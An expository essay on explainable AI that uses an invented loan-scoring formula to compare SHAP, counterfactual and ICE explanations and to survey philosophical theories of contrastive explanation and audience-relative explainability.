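# Explaining AI decisions to different users: contrastive, question-driven and actionable explanations

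## What it means to explain an AI decision to someone

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on how to tell people why an AI system produced a particular output. Most of it concerns machine learning, where software works out its own rules from past examples, so even the engineers who built a system may struggle to say how it reached a result. Lenders use such systems to assess applicants, doctors use them for diagnosis, and judges in some countries consult them before granting bail. The people who make these decisions and the people affected by them often want different reasons, so an explanation that helps one person can be useless to another.

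The person who receives an explanation is the explainee. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes explanation from interpretation, which people conflate in everyday speech. An explanation is the information a system provides about the cause of its output, and an interpretation is the understanding a person gains from that information. A lender can control the explanation it gives but can't guarantee that the applicant will understand it.

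An invented lender makes the difference easier to see. Its entire model is one formula:

score = 2 × monthly income (in thousands of euros) + 3 × years of on-time payment − 4 × open loans

The lender approves anyone who scores 20 or more. Ana earns 4,000 euros a month, has paid on time for four years and has two open loans. Her score is 8 + 12 − 8 = 12, so the lender refuses her. Real credit models are rarely this simple, but here every step of the calculation is visible, so any difficulty in explaining the refusal can't be due to the model's complexity.

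### One refusal, four questions

Ana wants to know what would get her the loan. She would get it if she paid off both open loans, because that would take her to exactly 20.

The loan officer who has to tell Ana she was refused wants to know whether to trust the score or whether a mistake in her file could account for it. If one of the two loans in the file is an error, Ana scores 16 and is still refused, but if both are errors, her application should be approved.

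The developer who maintains the formula wants to know whether it predicts repayment and whether four points is the right penalty for an open loan. Answering these questions requires the records of many past borrowers. The auditor wants to know whether the formula puts some groups at a disadvantage. An applicant with no loans and no payment record needs 10,000 euros a month to reach 20 points, which is hard on young people and recent immigrants. Ana's file alone would not show this.

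Suppose the lender gives all four of them the formula, which describes the model completely and exactly. Ana can work out her answer by hand if she is comfortable with the arithmetic. But the officer still doesn't know whether Ana's file is right, the developer doesn't know whether people like Ana would have repaid, and the auditor doesn't know who applies and who gets turned down. If the model had several million parameters, Ana couldn't work out her answer either.

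Tomsett and colleagues describe six roles around a machine learning system and use a loan application as one of their scenarios. Ana is the decision-subject, the developer is a creator, and the auditor is an examiner. Operators enter the data and read the result, while executors make the decision, so a loan officer may be either or both. The data-subjects are the earlier borrowers whose records trained the model. These people's interests can conflict. An applicant wants to know how to get a better score, but Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may fear that applicants could use this knowledge to game the system.

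In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the philosopher Carlos Zednik (2019) reuses the loan scenario and sorts the roles by the kind of question each one asks. A bank teller mainly asks what the system does: what to type in, in which format, and what comes out. Applicants, auditors and the employees who decide on the loan ask why, meaning which facts about the applicant the output reflects. Engineers ask how the system computes it. Zednik uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, on which a system is opaque *to someone* at a certain time if that person lacks the relevant knowledge of it. On this view, it makes little sense to call a model explainable without saying to whom.

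But a person's role is only a rough guide to what they need. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) points out that a label such as "model consumer" covers both a doctor and a patient, who know very different things. It proposes describing people by what they know, whether from textbooks, using tools or their own lives, and separately by what they are trying to do. Ana might be an accountant, which her role wouldn't show. People also hold several roles at once, as *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) notes. For example, a loan officer can apply for a loan.

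An explanation made for one role can sometimes help a person in another, so *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) seems to overstate the problem when it calls such explanations useless to the person who gets them. In Zednik's discussion, heatmaps, which are pictures that mark the parts of an input that weighed most in the result, help a teller find a mistyped date of birth and an engineer find inputs that the system could ignore. The teller and the engineer are both asking which inputs mattered, but Ana is asking a different question.

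### Types of explanation

Feature attribution shows which inputs mattered most to a prediction and which way each one pushed it, by giving each input a share of the credit or blame. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of the two dominant methods. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a short list of weights to the results, with the closest copies counting most. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

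*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the other method, SHAP. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP reveals the inputs to the model one at a time, measures how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages those changes over every possible order. For a weighted sum with independent inputs, an input's share simplifies to its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average value.

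Suppose the lender's average applicant earns 3,000 euros, has six years of on-time payment and one open loan, and so scores 20. Ana's shares are then:

- income: 2 × (4 − 3) = +2
- payment history: 3 × (4 − 6) = −6
- open loans: −4 × (2 − 1) = −4

They add up to −8, the change from 20 to Ana's 12. If the average income were 5,000 euros, Ana's income would get −2 instead of +2, even though neither Ana nor the formula had changed. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) make this point with their own loan example in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. To see what a salary contributed, one has to replace it with another salary, because it can't be removed from the application, and it is unclear which salary to use instead.

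A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have to differ for the output to change. The standard definition comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), who wanted explanations that help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. Ana's would read: "We refused you because you have two open loans. With no open loans, and everything else the same, we would have approved you." She would also have been approved with an income of 8,000 euros, or with seven years of on-time payment. Wachter and colleagues prefer the smallest change in principle, but which change is smallest depends on how one weighs a loan against a thousand euros of salary, and they suggest that offering several counterfactuals will often be more useful. Ana's recourse, which is her ability to get a different decision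 by changing things she can change, depends on which of these counterfactuals are within her control.

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how one prediction changes as one input goes up or down and the others stay fixed. Ana's curve for income is a straight line that rises two points per thousand euros, from 4 points at no income to 20 points at 8,000 euros. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced these curves because averages can mislead. In one of its simulations, the average curve is nearly flat, as if the input made no difference, while the individual curves rise steeply for some cases and fall steeply for others.

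Each type therefore has a scope, the set of questions that it can correctly answer. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, worked out the scope of all three for a person who applies for a higher credit card limit:

| Question | Feature attribution (SHAP) | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs had the biggest impact on this score? | yes | no | no |
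| Did this input's present value help or hurt? | yes | no | no |
| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | no | no | yes |
| What could the applicant change to reach a target score? | no | yes | yes |

Ana's figures show how the gaps arise. Payment history has the largest share of the blame, but the counterfactual about her loans leaves it out, so anyone who reads that counterfactual as a ranking will get the ranking wrong. She also couldn't tell from her income's share of +2 that doubling her income would win approval. The last "yes" in the table holds only if the inputs don't interact, because each ICE curve changes a single input and adding the effects from several curves otherwise gives the wrong total. The inputs don't interact in the lender's formula, but they usually do in a neural network.

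### Faithful, comprehensible, persuasive

An explanation can be good or bad in several ways. One is faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did. If the lender's letter gave "unstable employment" as the reason for the decision about Ana, it would sound reasonable but be unfaithful, because employment isn't in the formula. A faithful letter would show the calculation, 8 + 12 − 8 = 12, and the threshold of 20. Faithfulness is harder to judge for complex models, and researchers disagree about how faithful the common attribution methods are.

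Comprehensibility is how well the person receiving an explanation can draw correct conclusions from it. In the example of the three SHAP shares, the developer correctly reads +2 for income as "slightly above our average applicant". Ana may read it as "my income is fine, so earning more won't help", which is false, since every extra thousand euros adds two points. The list is equally faithful in both cases. Ribeiro and colleagues noted in 2016 that interpretability depends on the audience, since specialists may be able to follow a small network of probabilities while lay people are better off with a few weighted features.

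Persuasiveness is how far an explanation convinces people, regardless of whether the model is right or the explanation is faithful. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates an AI's answers to problems from a hard engineering entrance exam, which few of them could check for themselves. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 57 percent of them. People who also saw an argument for each answer, that a second AI model wrote after the fact, accepted 66 percent. Most of the increase came from right answers. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from roughly 53 to 58 percent, which is a small change with only 25 people in each group, so the study is more useful as an example of persuasion than as a measurement of it.

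An explanation is dangerous when it is persuasive but not faithful to the model's actual reasoning. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing account of the model's reasoning. The judge relies on that account even if it is false, with legal consequences for the defendant.

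### From expert systems to users

The wish for explanations is older than machine learning. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies rules written down from human specialists) that helped doctors choose antibiotics. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes its "why" and "how" explanations: a doctor could ask why the program requested a certain fact, or how it had reached a conclusion, and see the rules involved. The motive was practical, since physicians ignored an expert system's advice when it came without a rationale, according to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019). A successor, NEOMYCIN, added the strategy behind the rules so that students could learn from it.

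Expert systems lost favour in the 1990s, partly because so much of what experts know is hard to write down. Machine learning avoided that problem but left no human-written rules to show. The abbreviation XAI dates from 2004, and *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) credits its later popularity to a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. LIME and SHAP, which came out in these years, appealed mainly because they could produce attributions for almost any model, even one with no readable rules inside it.

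Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, complained that researchers were building explanations for themselves. Of the 17 relevant papers they found on a workshop reading list, one had based its method on findings from the social sciences and four had tested their explanations with people. They describe this as a quick scan, but *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found a similar pattern in industry, where the most common users of explanations inside organisations were engineers debugging their own models. Since then, influenced by Miller's longer review of how people explain things to each other, more researchers have started with the recipient's question and looked for a method to fit it.

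### Kinds of evidence

The claim that explanations should fit the people who receive them rests on four kinds of evidence. Theory can show what an answer to a given question must contain, and therefore which methods can't supply it, much as Ana's arithmetic does. It can't show what real applicants want to know, so researchers interview them. Interviews reveal questions that no designer had thought of, but a dozen participants are too few to show how common a question is, and people may ask for things that turn out not to help them.

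Experiments can show whether an explanation helped by comparing people who received it with people who didn't. The result holds for the outcome the researchers measured and may not carry over to others. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words whenever a model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help, although none of the highlights accurately describes what the model did. Most experiments also use volunteers with a few dollars at stake.

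Court cases and records of systems in use involve people whose loan, job or liberty depends on the decision. They show what an organisation disclosed when someone demanded reasons, and what a judge considered too little. But few disputes reach a judge, and a judge who finds an explanation legally sufficient has not tested whether the claimant understood it.

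## The theory of contrastive explanation

When Ana asks the lender "Why did you refuse me?", she doesn't say what she is comparing the refusal with. She may simply have expected approval, or she may be thinking of a neighbour who got a loan on a lower salary, or of a loan she got herself last year. Each comparison calls for a different answer. Most writers now call the outcome that occurred the "fact" and the alternative the questioner has in mind the "foil". A unilateral explanation gives the reasons for the fact alone, while a contrastive explanation answers "why this rather than that?" and cites only what makes the difference between the fact and the foil.

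Philosophers of science developed most of the theory in the 1980s, while arguing about what any explanation has to contain. They had car crashes, famines and diseases in mind. AI researchers took up their work about thirty years later.

### What a why-question leaves out

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel illustrated the problem in his book *Forms of Explanation* (1981) with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. The priest meant "rather than earn an honest living", but Sutton answers as if the foil were robbing corner shops. His reply is true and explains why he prefers banks to shops, but the priest learns nothing about why he steals. The story is apocryphal, according to the blog post *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*, and in other versions a reporter or a jailer asks the question.

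Bas van Fraassen had already built this idea into a definition in *The Scientific Image* (1980). On his analysis, a why-question has three parts:

- a topic P, which is the fact to explain
- a contrast class X, which is the topic together with its alternatives
- a relevance relation R, which settles what sort of thing counts as a reason

A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Someone who gives this answer claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false, that A is true, and that A bears the relevance relation R to P and X. Sutton and the priest agree on the topic but differ over the contrast class. People can also agree on both but differ over the relevance relation. Suppose the topic is that the lender refused Ana, and the only alternative is approval. Ana wants to know which facts in her file kept her below 20 points. A journalist who asks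 the same question in the same words may want to know why the lender penalises open loans at all, and the answer might be its past losses.

Van Fraassen left this relation to the context of the question. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that without limits on relevance, anything can explain anything. Any true statement can answer a why-question about any other if we stipulate a relation that holds between them. An astrologer could explain the date of John F. Kennedy's death by the position of the stars at his birth, and the answer would meet all four conditions.

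Van Fraassen can reply that a scientific explanation has to draw on accepted science, which has no place for the influence of the stars. But then the limit on what counts as relevant comes from science, and the three-part analysis is at best half of a theory of explanation. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon prefers the view that an explanation has to reveal the mechanism that produced the fact. Relevance then depends on how the world works, regardless of what the questioner cares about.

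For an AI model, this limit means that an input is relevant to an output only if the output depends on it. The letter that attributed Ana's refusal to unstable employment could address exactly the foil she had in mind and still be unfaithful if the model's output did not depend on her employment.

Salmon also records a disagreement about whether every explanation answers a why-question. Van Fraassen held that it does. Sylvain Bromberger, who had worked on why-questions in the 1960s, thought that some explanations instead answer "how could that possibly happen?" The developer's question from the previous section, whether four points is the right penalty for an open loan, isn't a why-question on either view, and a foil wouldn't help answer it.

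### Causal histories

In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis argues that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The causes of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an oncoming car. Each of these has its own causes, going back to the birth of the driver's grandmother and beyond. Nobody could tell the whole history, so every explanation selects from it. People who name different things as "the cause" of the crash needn't disagree about what happened. One may be looking for the cause that is easiest to fix, and another for the one that deserves blame.

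On this view, the explainer uses the foil to select which part of an event's causal history to give. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains also helped bring him to Melbourne, but it would have been part of the history of a trip to any of the other places too, so it doesn't explain the choice.

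Some outcomes therefore have a unilateral explanation but no contrastive one. If a process is truly random, the actual outcome has the same history that the other outcome would have had, so nothing explains why one happened rather than the other. Suppose the lender ran short of money and used a random draw to choose among applicants with exactly 20 points. The lender could explain to a losing applicant how she came to be in the draw, but not why someone else won instead of her.

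Lewis doubts that fitting an explanation to its recipient needs a theory of its own. He lists seven ways an explanation can fail. The information may be false, insufficient, a lucky guess, already known to the recipient, about the wrong part of the causal history, or too disorganized to take in, or it may leave the recipient's existing mistakes uncorrected. He says the same faults can occur when telling someone about Melbourne's rail and tram network. That seems right, but a practical problem remains. Whether information is already known, or about the wrong part of the causal history, depends on the reader, so nobody can find these faults by checking the lender's letter against its formula.

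### The Difference Condition

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton agrees that foils select causes but thinks Lewis chose the wrong test. Lewis's test is to cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. Suppose Smith has paresis, a disease of the brain that untreated syphilis can cause, and Jones doesn't. If both men had untreated syphilis, Smith's infection can't explain why he rather than Jones got paresis. Yet it passes the test, because Jones's own syphilis, not Smith's, would have been a cause of Jones's paresis. Similarly, if Oxford had invited Lewis too, the invitation from Monash would pass his test without explaining his choice.

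Lipton's replacement, the Difference Condition, requires an actual difference between the two histories. An explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. Smith's syphilis explains the contrast if Jones never had syphilis, but not if he did. Lipton compares this to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the logic behind a controlled experiment, in which two cases share every plausible cause but one.

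Lipton argues that comparing Smith with Jones makes the question more precise, even though the real interest is in Smith. "What would have been different if Smith had stayed healthy?" is too vague, because there are so many ways to stay healthy. The comparison holds fixed whatever the two men have in common, including similarities that the questioner doesn't know about, so the answer has to lie among their differences. The questioner gets what Lipton calls "sufficiency on the cheap", an answer that settles the question without a full list of causes.

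A full list of causes can even get in the way. Lipton imagines the owner of a car that belches black smoke receiving a complete explanation of the smoke. Many of the causes listed also keep the engine running, so removing one might leave the owner with a car that doesn't move. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally would be far more useful for the repair.

Lipton left several problems open. One is what makes an absent event the *corresponding* one. Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that has no bearing on why he chose Monash over Oxford. This problem doesn't arise for the lender's formula, where each input corresponds to itself, but it does for a model that reads letters of application, because a word in one letter needn't correspond to anything in another. Another problem is what to cite when several differences work against each other, as in Ana's case.

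### Ana against two foils

Suppose that the lender's approved applicants earn 5,000 euros on average and have five years of on-time payment and one open loan. Someone with exactly those figures scores 21. Bo, who also got a loan, earns 3,000 euros, has paid on time for six years and has one open loan, so he scores 20. Ana, with 4,000 euros, four years and two loans, scores 12. In a formula like this one, each input's part in the contrast is its weight times the difference between the two people:

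| Input | Ana compared with the average approved applicant | Ana compared with Bo |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 × (4 − 5) = −2 | 2 × (4 − 3) = +2 |
| Payment history | 3 × (4 − 5) = −3 | 3 × (4 − 6) = −6 |
| Open loans | −4 × (2 − 1) = −4 | −4 × (2 − 1) = −4 |
| Total | −9 | −8 |

Both columns are exact, and each adds up to the gap between the two scores. But open loans are the main factor in one column and payment history in the other. Income changes sign because Ana earns less than the average approved applicant and more than Bo. A letter to Ana could therefore faithfully list her income as a factor against her or in her favour, depending on whom she is compared with.

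Bo's figures match those of the average applicant in the earlier SHAP example, and the shares are the same too. For a weighted sum, a SHAP attribution is a contrast with the average applicant. The average applicant is therefore the foil, although this isn't shown in the list of shares, and Ana may have no interest in that comparison.

The comparison with Bo also illustrates Lipton's problem of opposing differences. On a strict reading of the Difference Condition, the lender would mention only Ana's payment history and loans, because her higher income didn't contribute to her refusal. But Ana may be asking about Bo because she earns more than he does. She would then want to know that she was two points ahead on income and ten behind on everything else. The arithmetic gives all three numbers but doesn't determine which of them the lender should mention.

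Another foil would have made this easier. Suppose Cleo has the same income and payment history as Ana but no open loans, and so scores 20. The loans are the only difference between them, so they account for all eight points. Lipton calls this kind of contrast sensible. It holds enough fixed for the question to have a definite answer.

### Does contrast reduce to ordinary explanation?

The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben argued that contrastive explanation needs no special theory because it reduces to ordinary explanation. On the simplest version of this view, explaining why the lender refused Ana rather than Bo just means explaining why it refused Ana and why it didn't refuse Bo. The view has some merit, because the two calculations, 8 + 12 − 8 = 12 for Ana and 6 + 18 − 4 = 20 for Bo, contain everything in the right-hand column of the table, and anyone who has both can subtract one from the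 other.

Lipton replies that someone can explain a fact without being able to explain the contrast. The usual account of why the mercury in a thermometer rose explains why it rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass, because the account assumes that the glass held. Ruben could add an explanation of why the glass held, so this example isn't decisive. Lipton's point about sufficiency is stronger. Someone who knows that open loans lower the score, and that Ana's and Cleo's files are identical apart from the loans, can explain why Cleo did better without knowing the exact weights, the threshold or either score. That knowledge wouldn't be enough to fully explain either outcome.

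So when every step of a model is visible, Ruben is right that contrast adds no new facts. It does save the person receiving the explanation from doing a subtraction, which is easy with three inputs but impractical by hand with several thousand.

### From philosophy to AI

In 1990 the psychologist Denis Hilton connected this logic to conversation. He argued that explaining is something one person does for another, and that it follows the same rules as any cooperative conversation. Hilton took the rules from the philosopher Paul Grice: speakers should say what they believe to be true, say as much as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant, and be clear. Listeners rely on these rules to draw conclusions from what a speaker mentions. If the loan officer explains the difference between Ana and Bo by mentioning only Ana's open loans, she will assume that the loans mattered most, because a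 cooperative speaker would have mentioned anything more important. She would be wrong, since she lost six points for her payment history and four for her extra loan.

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) brought this literature to AI researchers. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew four main findings from them. People ask for contrastive explanations. They expect one or two selected causes, seldom the full list. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. Explanation is also social, so what an explainer says depends on what they think the explainee already believes.

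Miller's running example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. Suppose it labels a picture "beetle". Beetles have six legs and spiders have eight, so the number of legs explains why the program chose beetle rather than spider. Flies also have six legs, and in Miller's simplified table they differ from beetles only in having five eyes instead of two, so when the foil is a fly, the explanation has to cite the number of eyes.

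Miller sees two advantages for AI. A person who names a foil points to the part of the model they don't understand, and the explainer needs to know only what differs between fact and foil. He complains that most programs that accept contrastive questions don't use the second advantage. As in Ruben's reduction, they return two complete explanations, and they leave the user to compare them.

Miller's claim that people *always* ask for contrasts is harder to accept. He notes that Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber disagree. They think people sometimes ask why something happened out of plain curiosity, and then want an unbroken chain of causes. A new developer who wants to learn how the lender's scoring works might want this kind of explanation. Even if people do think in contrasts, it takes experiments to find out whether contrastive explanations of AI outputs help them.

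### "Rather than" and "but"

In later work, Miller distinguished two easily confused questions, "Why P rather than Q?" and "Why P here but Q there?" He used structural causal models, which describe a situation with variables. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and equations determine the rest.

The question "Why P rather than Q?" concerns a single situation in which P happened and Q didn't. Answering it requires finding which changes to the variables would have produced Q. "Why P here but Q there?" concerns two situations, one where P happened and one where Q did, so it can be answered by comparing what happened in each.

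Ana can ask the lender either question. "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" is about her own file and an approval that never happened. Several changes to her file would have led to approval, such as having no open loans or seven years of on-time payment, and the question doesn't specify which one she means. "Why did you refuse me but approve Bo?" is about two files that the lender already has, so there is only one set of differences, which the table shows. If Ana asks why the lender refused her this year but approved her last year, the answer may not be in her figures, because the lender may have raised its threshold in the meantime.

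### Several possible outcomes

Many AI systems score several possible outputs and choose the highest. Suppose a second lender offers small loans and full loans, and gives each applicant whichever scores higher:

small loan = 2 × income + years of on-time payment − open loans + 5

full loan = 2 × income + 3 × years of on-time payment − 4 × open loans

Ana scores 8 + 4 − 2 + 5 = 15 for the small loan and 8 + 12 − 8 = 12 for the full loan, so she gets the small one. A unilateral explanation of the 15 points would start with her income, which supplies eight of them. But her income adds eight points to the full loan too. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives:

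small − full = −2 × years + 3 × open loans + 5 = −8 + 6 + 5 = 3

Income is no longer part of the explanation. Ana got the small loan rather than the full one because her open loans and the five points that this lender adds to every small loan together outweighed her payment history, which favoured the full loan by eight points. If she asked why she got a small loan rather than nothing, income would matter again. If the lender refuses anyone who scores below 10 on both formulas, Ana would have been refused without the eight points for her income, because she would have scored 7 and 4.

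The last layer of a typical neural-network classifier works in the same way. The earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers, *h*, which is the network's internal state. Each possible output has its own list of weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*. The network multiplies each number in *h* by the matching weight, adds the results and the constant, and so gets a score for that output. The gap between the fact P and the foil Q is:

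score(P) − score(Q) = (w_P − w_Q) · h + (b_P − b_Q)

The gap depends only on the part of *h* that lies along *u*, the difference between the two weight vectors. This part, the projection of *h* onto *u*, is ((u · h) / (u · u)) × u. For Ana at the second lender, *h* is (4, 4, 2) and *u* is (2, 1, −1) − (2, 3, −4) = (0, −2, 3). The projection is about (0, 0.31, −0.46), and its income entry would be zero whatever she earned.

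In 2021, Alon Jacovi and colleagues used this projection to explain programs that classify text. The numbers inside a real network don't have names like "income", so the projection means little by itself. To connect it to the text, the researchers removed words or concepts and measured how the projected part changed. A phrase can strongly affect the score of the fact but barely affect the choice between the fact and one particular foil. The subtraction is exact only for the last layer. Earlier layers mix the inputs together, so removing one word can change how the network processes the others.

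### Contrast without numbers

*Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extended contrastive explanation to description logics, formal languages for writing down facts and rules so that a program can draw conclusions from them. Medical vocabularies such as SNOMED CT use them. In the paper's example, a company hires people who are qualified and AI experts, and anyone who publishes or works in an AI field counts as an expert. Alice and Bob are both qualified, but Alice publishes on machine learning and Bob on pure mathematics. Bob wants to know why the company hired her and not him.

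The method first finds a minimal set of statements from which Alice's hiring follows. Then it finds what it would have to add for Bob's hiring to follow too, and removes whatever the two arguments share. "Alice is qualified" and "Bob is qualified" are different statements, but the method treats them as shared because they differ only in the name. The remaining difference is that Alice publishes on machine learning and Bob doesn't. At least for comparisons between two people, this defines Lipton's "corresponding event" precisely as the same statement with the other person's name in it.

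A literal translation of Lipton's condition didn't work because it could leave out facts that the reader needs. For example, Bob's hiring would follow if mathematics were a field of AI, since he publishes on mathematics. The literal version would include the assumption about mathematics but not Bob's publications, so a reader couldn't see what the assumption had to do with him. Mahmood and colleagues therefore start from the whole argument for the foil and separate its true statements from its missing ones. When several explanations are possible, they prefer the one in which the arguments for the fact and the foil are most alike. They would choose "Bob doesn't publish on machine learning" over "Bob doesn't work in machine learning", because Alice qualified by publishing.

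The method also covers questions about a single person, such as why Bob counts as a theorist rather than an AI expert. Explanations for these are harder to compute. Even in a simple description logic, deciding whether such a question has an explanation of a given size is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Comparisons between two individuals don't have this problem, and Mahmood and colleagues tested a program for them on 41 existing knowledge bases. The explanations were short, averaging 1.35 statements about the fact and one missing statement about the foil, and each took about 0.4 seconds to compute. The program chose the facts and foils automatically, so the test measured size and speed without involving users who had questions of their own.

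### Where the foil comes from

In practice, explainees often leave the foil unstated. If the system defaults to reading "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not-P?", answering amounts to giving all the causes of P, according to an argument by Lipton that Miller reports. The system therefore needs a more specific foil, which it can get from three main sources.

It can ask the user. Asking is the most direct way to find out what they want to know, but the user has to make an effort and may not know which outputs are possible. In an imaginary dialogue Miller wrote for the arthropod program, a person asks why it didn't label an eight-legged animal an octopus. The program replies that it classifies only arthropods. The person learns something useful about the program, although the reply doesn't contrast two of its outputs.

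The system can also contrast the decision with the model's runner-up, the output with the second-highest score. A runner-up is available for every prediction and requires nothing from the user. It suits an engineer who wants to know what determined a close decision. But it depends only on the model and ignores what the user expected. If Ana had expected the second lender to turn her away, explaining why she didn't get the full loan would not address what surprised her.

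The system can also predict what the person would have answered and use that as the foil. According to Miller, surprise prompts many why-questions, and this method tries to address that surprise. He suggests that a system could infer likely foils from what is abnormal about a case and, in some settings, from eye gaze or gestures. If the prediction is wrong, the person gets an answer to a question they didn't ask. Naming the foil in the explanation ("compared with a full loan, ...") would at least let them notice the mismatch. If the predicted answer is the same as the model's output, it can't serve as a foil, and the system has to find one elsewhere.

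### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

Contrastive explanations are easy to confuse with counterfactual ones, partly because some authors call the foil a counterfactual. Miller uses "foil" for an *outcome* that didn't occur and "counterfactual" for a hypothetical case in which a *cause* didn't occur. So a contrastive explanation cites actual facts, while a counterfactual explanation cites a hypothetical change to the input.

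The two can cite different inputs. At the second lender, Ana's payment history favoured the full loan, while her open loans and the fixed five points favoured the small one. With two more years of on-time payment, she would score 17 for the small loan and 18 for the full loan, and so get the full loan. That counterfactual is correct, but it cites an input that already favoured the foil. If Ana took it as the reason for the decision, she would wrongly blame her payment history.

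A contrast can also mislead her if she takes it as advice. She trails Bo most on payment history at the first lender, by six points. If she made up those two years and nothing else changed, she would score 18, and the lender would still refuse her.

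## Why a faithful explanation can fail its reader

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a small neural network. The network takes the same three inputs and passes them through two layers of 100 units each, so it has 10,601 weights and constants. When Ana asks why she was refused, the lender sends her all 10,601 numbers, with instructions for combining them.

This explanation is perfectly faithful because it is the model itself. Ana could work through it by hand, but the 10,400 multiplications would take about 29 hours at ten seconds each and would only give her the score she already knew. To find out whether paying off a loan would help, she would have to do the whole calculation again.

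People usually want an explanation for a practical purpose, such as predicting what the model would do with a different file, checking for a mistake, or contesting the result. The list of numbers contains everything the model does, but almost nobody could use it for any of these purposes. So faithfulness isn't sufficient, though it may still be necessary. The list may still count as an explanation, but philosophers disagree about that.

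### Four ways to fail

Ana's list fails because it has too much detail. As Schuster and Boge write in *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025), the most faithful explanation of a network is a complete description, and making it easier to grasp always means leaving details out. They cite Anders Søgaard, who treats this as a search for the approximation that minimises a weighted sum of its size and its discrepancy from the model. The right weights depend on the reader. A developer looking for a bug will accept a long explanation for the sake of accuracy, while someone deciding whether to trust a single prediction generally won't.

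A short explanation can still fail if it uses unfamiliar concepts. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, imagine a system that predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images. It follows a simple rule that the more activity there is in a certain set of pixels, the more likely a jam is. If those pixels show the turn-off onto a main road to the junction, an engineer can see why the rule works and ask whether it will still work when roadworks divert the traffic. If the pixels are scattered across several cameras, the rule is just as short and faithful, but the engineer has no concept for what those pixels show. If they show a car park across town, the engineer knows what the rule is about but not why it predicts jams.

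An explanation can also answer the wrong question. Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital tool for detecting sepsis. The clinicians cared little about what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment was the same regardless. They wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it, and which decisions it was meant to support. *Putting Explainable AI In Context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) uses the term "institutional explanation" for an account of why a system is reliable and suited to its task. Even an exact feature attribution for a single patient could not provide such an account.

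Finally, an explanation may give the reader nothing to act on. A military hospital in Beijing used a model to predict whether patients with brain injuries would regain consciousness within a year. Its inputs included the patient's age, the cause of the injury and the time since it happened. An explanation that attributed a bad prognosis to age could be correct but give the family nothing they could change. They might still want it, perhaps to judge how far to trust the prediction, so whether the explanation fails depends on what they need it for.

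### Building the reader into the definition

Some philosophers conclude that suiting the reader is part of what makes something an explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) distinguishes non-pragmatic theories, which define an explanation as the correct answer to a question, from pragmatic theories, which define it as a good answer to give to a particular audience.

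In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) bases the argument for the pragmatic view on the field's purpose. People explain a model to make it understandable to those with a stake in it, so nobody can say what an explanation method should achieve without first saying what understanding is. Páez also relaxes the traditional requirement that explanations be true, arguing that many machine learning models make it impossible to meet. Zednik's definition of opacity also supports the pragmatic view. It treats a system as opaque only relative to a particular person, so a method that makes the system less opaque to engineers may do nothing for Ana.

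Nyrup and Robinson give the most precise version. Like Hilton, they treat explaining as a form of communication, and they define understanding as the ability to draw the right conclusions. Someone who has learned from a textbook that hard disks store programs and that overheating damages components doesn't understand computers if they can't work out why one has stopped. They therefore call a model explainable to an audience to the extent that an explainer can give that audience the information it needs to draw the conclusions required for a given purpose.

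Whoever is discussing the explanation sets the purpose, and they needn't be the audience. A regulator can hold that applicants should be able to contest a refusal, even if most of them only want the loan. This is an advantage over asking people what they want to know, because Ana may not realise she could contest the decision. The definition also gives a sensible result for the 10,601 numbers. They make the refusal explainable to a programmer, who can load them into a computer and try different files, but not to Ana.

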